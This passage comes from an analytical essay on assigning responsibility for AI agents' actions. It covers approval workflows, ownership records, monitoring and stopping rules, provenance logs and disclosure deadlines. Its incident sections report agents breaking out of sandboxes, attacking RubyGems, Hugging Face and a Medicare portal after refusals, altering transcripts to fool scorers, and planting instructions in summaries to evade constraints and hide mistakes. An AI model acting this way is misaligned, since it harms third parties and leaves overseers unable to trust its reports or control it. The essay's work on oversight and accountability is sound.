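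Review can fail even if the sorting works. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command. The reviewer here may well do better, because she has 15 minutes and knows that every item in her queue could do permanent damage, but the experiment didn't test those conditions. It should help to show her the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, as OpenAI advises, rather than the name of a familiar tool. If she is off sick, the change has to wait, because letting the agent proceed without an answer would remove the approval step.

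### Who answers for the other 380?

Romanchuk and Bondar treat merging code and releasing it as irreversible or costly decisions, so on their account each of the 400 changes might need someone who understands it. That seems too strict for a release the company can undo in five minutes. But someone still has to answer for the changes nobody reads, and one of their options is to assign an owner to the whole batch or system. They say this makes a person responsible again, but requires new organisational structures and "acceptance of aggregate risk".

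This may not work by their own definition of capacity, because the owner can't understand 380 changes she hasn't seen. If responsibility requires understanding each change, giving her the title only moves the responsibility vacuum from the reviewer to her.

However, she makes a different decision, to let a certain kind of change through unread, and she can understand that one. She needs to know what such changes can touch, what the worst of them could do, how often they go wrong and how long it takes to undo one. She can learn about the worst case from the reach test and the limits, and about how often things go wrong from a sample. After five hours on the irreversible changes, the reviewer could spend two more on a random sample of eight others.

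If a reviewer reads a random sample of eight otherwise unread changes a day, she reads 160 over 20 working days. If 1% of the unread changes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 80%, assuming she recognises a fault when she reads one. If only one in a thousand is faulty, the chance is about 15%. The owner will therefore learn about common faults within a month or two, but sampling won't tell her much about a rare disaster, so she has to rely on the limits and the backup for that.

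If a change causes harm, the owner can explain why the company let it through unread and what it had done to contain the damage. She may not be able to explain the change itself without records of the agent's steps. This is less than patients might want, but much more than the records company could have told them before. The owner is to blame if she never asked about the worst case, or if she continued the arrangement after the sample showed problems. If she did her job and the harm was one of the few that slip through, she still accepted a risk on behalf of patients who had no say in it, so the company should compensate them without waiting for proof of fault.

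An owner can also be responsible for too many agents. One person can remember the limits of three agents with similar tasks, but a chief technology officer who owns all 200 of a company's agents can't know what each one can access.

### What has anyone measured?

The official advice mostly agrees on owners, restricted access and human approval for dangerous actions, but differs on how much to entrust to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before automating it. OpenAI, which sells agents, expects companies to widen an agent's access as they gain evidence that the limits work. Its approach is reasonable if the evidence comes from testing those limits. A few months without incident are weaker evidence, because a rare disaster may not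 have happened yet.

Much of this guidance is provisional. The NCSC's advice of August 2026 is a blog post that formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how companies should identify agents and control their access. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but it is not a standard that deployers can comply with.

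The core of this advice dates back to at least 2023, when an OpenAI paper on governing agentic AI systems recommended restricting what agents can do, requiring approval for important actions and keeping the ability to shut agents down. OpenAI presented these as initial ideas with many open questions. Three years later, the ideas have become checklists, but several of the questions are still open.

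The six agencies' guide contains more than a hundred recommendations and OpenAI's guide has a seven-point checklist for security chiefs, but neither reports any measurements of how much harm its practices prevent. The agencies also don't rank their recommendations, so a firm with one security engineer has to guess which matter most.

Mao and colleagues tested a method that derives requirements for human oversight from an analysis of responsibility gaps. On six of seven measures of quality, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores than documents produced with a standard method. The participants were mostly students, and the study didn't test the method on real industrial projects. It also didn't measure whether better documents lead to fewer accidents.

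Anthropic's experiment comes closer, because it counted how many dangerous commands got past an automatic check and how many got past people. It supports limits that hold without a person watching, though only in a test environment. The incidents provide weaker evidence. Railway's off-site copies apparently saved PocketOS, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. These cases show that a safeguard can work but not how often it does, because nobody publishes a report when a key with limited permissions prevents a deletion.

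A deployer can at least measure some things itself, such as how many systems an agent can get into during a test, before and after unneeded permissions are removed, and how long a restore takes. These figures don't measure harm, but they are better than just checking a box for "least privilege".

### A one-page responsibility record

According to DIGIT, the NCSC advised organisations in August to document which activities are inside and outside an agent's scope, any "red lines" it must not cross, and the services it can access directly or indirectly. All of this fits on one page, along with the owner's name. The deployer should also record there who may widen the agent's access, because that decision tends to come up when a job is stuck and somebody is in a hurry.

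If an agent needs extra access to somebody else's data to make a repair, neither the programmer who wants the repair nor the agent's owner should be able to approve the access alone. Requiring two approvals will delay some urgent work. Any extra access should expire automatically, because otherwise a permission meant for one afternoon could still be in place next year.

The record can fail in the same way as the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed without noticing what it said. It helps to include facts that someone has to go and find out, such as the date of the last restore. Here is how the records company might have filled it in, with invented names and figures:

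| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and task | Coding agent that repairs test environments and proposes code changes |
| Owner | Marta Kovacs, head of infrastructure. She can pause the agent, revoke its keys and refuse new tasks without asking anyone. Her deputy, Tom Reilly, has the same powers. |
| In scope | Reading and editing code, creating and deleting test volumes, proposing changes |
| Out of scope | Live records, backups, payments, e-mail, any machine outside the company |
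| Credentials | Its own account and one key for the test project, which expires after an hour |
| Last reach test | 2 November. Found a password on the build server that led to the live records. Reilly removed it and replaced the key behind it. A second test on 4 November found no route. |
| Limits | Three copies of the agent at once, ten deletions an hour and $200 a day, for all copies together. The cloud account enforces all three. |
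| Irreversible actions | Any release that deletes or overwrites live data. A reviewer who didn't request the change must approve it. No answer means no. |
| Changes nobody reads | Reversible ones only. Kovacs answers for them, and the reviewer reads eight a day at random. |
| Backup | Daily copy with another provider, under an account that no everyday login can open. Last restored on 30 October, in four hours. |
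| Who may widen access | Kovacs and the head of patient data together, in writing, for seven days at most, after a new reach test. The programmer, the vendor and the agent can't. |
| Review date | 1 February, or earlier if the vendor changes the model |

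## How should an agent be stopped, its actions reconstructed and the injured party told?

Marta Kovacs can pause her company's agent without asking anyone, but first she has to find out that something is wrong and decide what to do, and then the pause has to take effect. The agent keeps working throughout. If it takes *r* actions a second, the number of actions before it stops is

*A* = *r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

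In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI sets targets for the first two of these times. It wants its monitors, AI systems that read agents' reasoning and actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. It expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that takes one action a second would take 3,600 actions in that hour.

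The real number could be higher, because time is counted only from when a monitor detects something, and OpenAI gives no target for halting. On 19 July its responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping runs, long enough for 20,000 actions at the same rate. OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were slower, taking fewer than 300 actions an hour even if they fitted all 17,600 into two and a half days, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Responding an hour late would have been tolerable against a campaign that lasted for days, but useless in the records case, where the agent deleted everything in eleven seconds and only a limit set in advance could have helped.

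### Stopping without asking anyone

A program that halts an agent as soon as a monitor raises an alert removes the delay while a person decides. If detection and halting take five seconds, an agent that takes one action a second will take five actions, instead of the 3,600 it would take in an hour. However, every false alarm will also stop an agent.

Suppose a company starts 10,000 agent runs a day and one of them goes badly wrong. Its monitor catches that run but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 a day. If each needless stop costs $50 in lost work, stopping every flagged run automatically costs about $5,000 a day. That is worth paying if an incident would, on average, do more than $5,000 of damage in the time a person needs to decide whether to stop the run. An agent with access to live medical records could easily do that much damage, unlike one confined to a test volume.

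Leaving the decision to people also has a drawback, because they may not be able to check every alert in time. If each alert takes half an hour to check, 101 alerts take about 50 hours. Three reviewers working eight hours each can clear 48, and under a rule like OpenAI's, staff would have to pause the activity behind the other 53 because nobody had cleared them in time. So a company with too few reviewers ends up with something close to automatic stopping, but an hour later. OpenAI limits the problem by paging people only for the most severe alerts. It is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

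OpenAI's rule mainly changes who has to justify their decision. On 27 June the on-call staff identified the source of an alert and advised that the run could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run once they confirmed that the alert was real. An employee who stops an expensive experiment on a Sunday can point to the rule, while anyone who lets it continue has to show why. That protects junior staff from becoming a moral crumple zone, provided managers don't punish them for false alarms.

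### Who decides at OpenAI now?

The rest of OpenAI's August plan for responding to incidents is mostly about getting information to someone with authority. It lists behaviour that should trigger an escalation: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another organisation's security. The message board that a team saw in May would have qualified for escalation. Each level of severity is to have its own response. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity, isolate systems, approve a restart or coordinate notices to affected parties.

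OpenAI lists these measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes many of them in the future tense. Some have since gone further:

| Part of the plan | In August 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Expanding | Covers all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, of its most advanced models |
| Route for employees to report misbehaviour | Planned | Open to any employee since September |
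| Termination if nobody answers | In development | Unclear |
| Triggers by severity | In development | Unclear |
| Response teams and decision rights | Planned | Unclear |

OpenAI's monitoring now has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI says that when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is much better than in July, but an agent taking one action a second could still have taken up to 1,080 actions before anyone looked. OpenAI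 also says that when it replayed the July activity with the new safeguards, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process that includes a route for employees' reports. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A team that saw agents leaving one another messages would now know where to report it. But this route doesn't determine who can stop a run. The new stopping rule applies to the safety, security and research teams together, and each may wait for another to act. The decision rights are meant to prevent that, so they matter more than another monitor would.

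### What a usable record contains

Once the agent has stopped, somebody has to work out what it did and on whose behalf. For the original records case, a usable record might look like this, with invented details:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Coding agent, second of three copies, with the exact model version |
| For whom? | The records company, at the programmer's request |
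| Under what instruction? | Repair the test environment |
| With whose credentials? | A key that the infrastructure team issued, which the agent found in a file |
| What did it do? | Deleted the live volume at 16:42:07 |
| Who approved it? | Nobody. A manager had switched approvals off in March |

If the log recorded only the deletion and the key, an investigator would suspect the infrastructure team. The entry about how the agent obtained the key shows that nobody gave it the key on purpose, and the last entry leads the investigator to the manager. If the log left out the instruction, the investigator couldn't tell whether the programmer had asked for the deletion.

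Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want such records to support a calculation of responsibility. Provenance here means a record of how an outcome came about. They require it to measure each party's contribution, to let an investigator trace the harm back to that party, and to build up while the agent is running, so that someone can still intervene. A party's causal contribution is

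κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | what happened without that party's decisions)

Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Under this standard, a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding tests that would have revealed a danger. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as certifiers and standards bodies, if they could have closed the gap but didn't.

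In the records case the deletion happened, so its probability given everyone's decisions is 1. Without the key that probability would have been 0, so the infrastructure team's κ is 1. Suppose the model company could have trained its model to stop and ask half the time, which gives the company a κ of 0.5. If the manager had left approvals on, the programmer might still have approved the deletion, as about 86% of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. At that rate, the manager's κ is only 0.14. If all three could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility is left over, the team gets 61%, the model company 30% and the manager 9%.

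The manager's share is small only because people are bad at reading prompts. If the programmer always caught dangerous commands, the manager's κ would be 1 and his share 40% for the same decision. The share may fairly reflect how much difference he made, but it is a poor measure of his carelessness. Foreseeability is also all or nothing, so a party that knew about the danger gets no larger share than one that merely should have known.

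Hu and colleagues suggest estimating κ from logs, permissions and re-runs with one element changed. They don't claim that anyone can observe it directly, but they report preliminary experiments in which they could estimate causal contributions while agents were still working. Their formula still leaves the narrow culpability gap. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, every individual share is zero. If no institution could have closed the gap either, all the responsibility belongs to no one.

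The claim that such provenance is the "only viable basis" for making responsibility computable seems too strong for most practical purposes. A court can find that leaving a powerful key in a file was careless without calculating each party's share of responsibility. But it needs to know where the key was, who put it there and what the agent did with it.

### Tracing an attack back to its owner

RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, had none of this information when somebody flooded it with malicious packages on 11 May 2026. It suspended new sign-ups for several days, and a member of its security team called the flood a "major malicious attack". Four months later, researchers linked the packages to OpenAI's agents.

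The researchers worked from traces the agents had left in public. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The code looked machine-written, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web service that OpenAI's agents had also used heavily on a dormant German wiki. The researchers had also studied that wiki, where agents had left about 17,000 posts. They rebuilt its deleted pages from copies in the edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes.

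In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki the most convincing clue to OpenAI's involvement. The letters "oai" are weaker evidence, since anyone could put them in a package name to incriminate OpenAI. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that even after the researchers published, RubyGems said it couldn't determine whether AI agents had made the packages. OpenAI settled the question by confirming that its agents had used the site. It said their tasks were benign and that they were retrieving public information. The researchers also report an attempt to steal users' credentials through an unknown flaw, but RubyGems found no evidence that it had succeeded.

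If the agents had carried identifiers, RubyGems could have known on the first day whose they were. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" for this purpose, and the draft proposal for NIST covers the identity of agents inside companies. But an identifier is easily lost when an agent works through someone else's machine. The RubyGems agents got RubyDoc.info, a site that generates documentation for Ruby packages, to run their code and fetch pages from British council websites, so a council that checked its logs would presumably have found RubyDoc.info, not OpenAI.

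A developer could attach the identifier to all traffic leaving its network, so that identification doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It would also help to require each large developer to keep records of that traffic and to answer within a fixed time when an injured party asks whether an attack came from its network. Under such a rule, RubyGems could have sent its evidence to a handful of companies in May. This would still depend on developers being honest and keeping complete records.

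Willison thinks OpenAI stayed silent either because it couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or because it knew about the attack and chose not to contact RubyGems. He considers both bad. OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs at the time, so a slow search is a plausible explanation, but in that case outsiders with a fraction of the evidence found the attack before OpenAI did.

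### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The easiest ways to find out what an agent did are to ask it or to read the transcript of its commands and their results, but neither is reliable enough on its own.

Agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined after the Hugging Face break-in. They broke out of their container, the sealed-off space where their commands ran, and replaced part of the software that ran those commands. The transcript could then show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows an agent's command to print "REAL" followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

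All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than investigators. Setting them up also left visible traces. But the researchers can't rule out that they missed subtler cases, and their search failed to catch some alterations they knew about. An investigator who relies on an agent's transcript has to consider whether the agent could have changed it.

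Agents' summaries have a similar weakness. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, it writes a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing data. These summaries are excellent evidence of the concealment, but they would mislead anyone who took them as an accurate account of the work.

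A record the agent couldn't write to is better. In the records case, that would be the storage provider's log of the deletion request, or a separate system's copy of the agent's commands, made as they arrived. For the piano tuner, it would be her own server's log, if the agent hadn't deleted it to free up space.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Someone also has to read the records, and the developer has an interest in what they show. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. METR argues this partly on the grounds that such incidents are common, and in May 2026 it published 44 cases from several developers in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators should find out what the agents did and why, how training produced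 the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| What METR asks for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
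| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions with the investigators. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out what was missing. It had also withdrawn the research model from its own researchers.

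Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a damaging report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure is a serious objection to investigations by invitation, even when the investigators are honest.

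They also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another described an attacker's malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying, but they warn that it may have misled them deliberately. Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed that copies of the same model had written those instructions to conceal mistakes, which makes the warning look justified.

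Their remit also excluded which employees knew what and who approved the restart on 7 July, the two points that matter most for assigning responsibility. Outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's own report and on journalists for this information, though the lawsuits may eventually provide some too. An investigator with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes, could demand the staff's messages as well as the agents'. Such an investigation would be slower and expose trade secrets to more people, but METR thinks a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts quickly.

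### 83 days to an e-mail

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had met refusals, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

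The government's main complaint was about how late it heard. Documents tabled in parliament in November show the sequence, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
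| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach are partly understandable, because it found the incident by searching through billions of runs. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse. OpenAI knew that a flaw in a government server let outsiders run instructions on it without a password, and anyone could have found that flaw in the meantime.

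OpenAI sent its e-mail to an inbox for security reports from the public, and described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. OpenAI's agent had exploited that weakness, so the company was closer to an intruder than to a researcher who had come across it and might reasonably write in this way. It should have made sure that somebody responsible had received the message.

Services Australia was slow too. It took five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without the e-mail, the agency might never have learned of the breach. An injured party can't demand an explanation for a harm it hasn't noticed, so it often has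 to rely on the company that caused the harm to disclose it.

### How long may a developer wait?

In September OpenAI adopted its own rules for disclosing such cases. It published them in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. A case can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

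Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes three timelines for disclosure. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. So the cases with an injured outsider, where a delay does the most damage, are the most likely to have no deadline. The risk that others will exploit an unfixed flaw can be a good reason to delay publication, but it isn't a reason to delay telling the victim privately.

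The Australians had not known about the framework either. A member of the minister's staff read about the two deadlines on 18 September and asked whether OpenAI was about to announce the Medicare breach. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish without the other. Such an agreement would have protected the government from an awkward surprise, but it would also have allowed the government to delay telling the public.

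The legal deadlines are stricter on paper:

| | Deadline for the developer | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour rule an authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
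| European Union | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act. Its voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

If these deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code's rule for cyber breaches and 27 August under California's. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. A shorter deadline is less useful if it runs only from discovery, because a company can then delay the deadline by searching its logs slowly.

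The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside all three anyway. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, and New York's amended law is largely based on California's. The European rules cover serious incidents involving models on the European market, but the breach involved an internal agent that did limited damage in Australia. The piano tuner's loss would also be too small to qualify.

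Even when the rules apply, the report goes to a public authority, and none of the three requires the developer to tell the person or organisation its agent harmed. Data-protection laws often give people a right to hear about a breach, but they place the duty on whoever held the data, which in this case was Services Australia, and it didn't know about the breach.

A separate duty to notify the injured party would fill this gap with little extra burden. The developer would have to write within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agent had entered someone's system. It would report what the agent had accessed and whether the way in was still open, address the notice to a named person if it could find one, and follow up until somebody replied. Some notices would be false alarms, and the tuner would spend an evening checking her server unnecessarily, but without any notice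 she could be left not knowing whom to ask.
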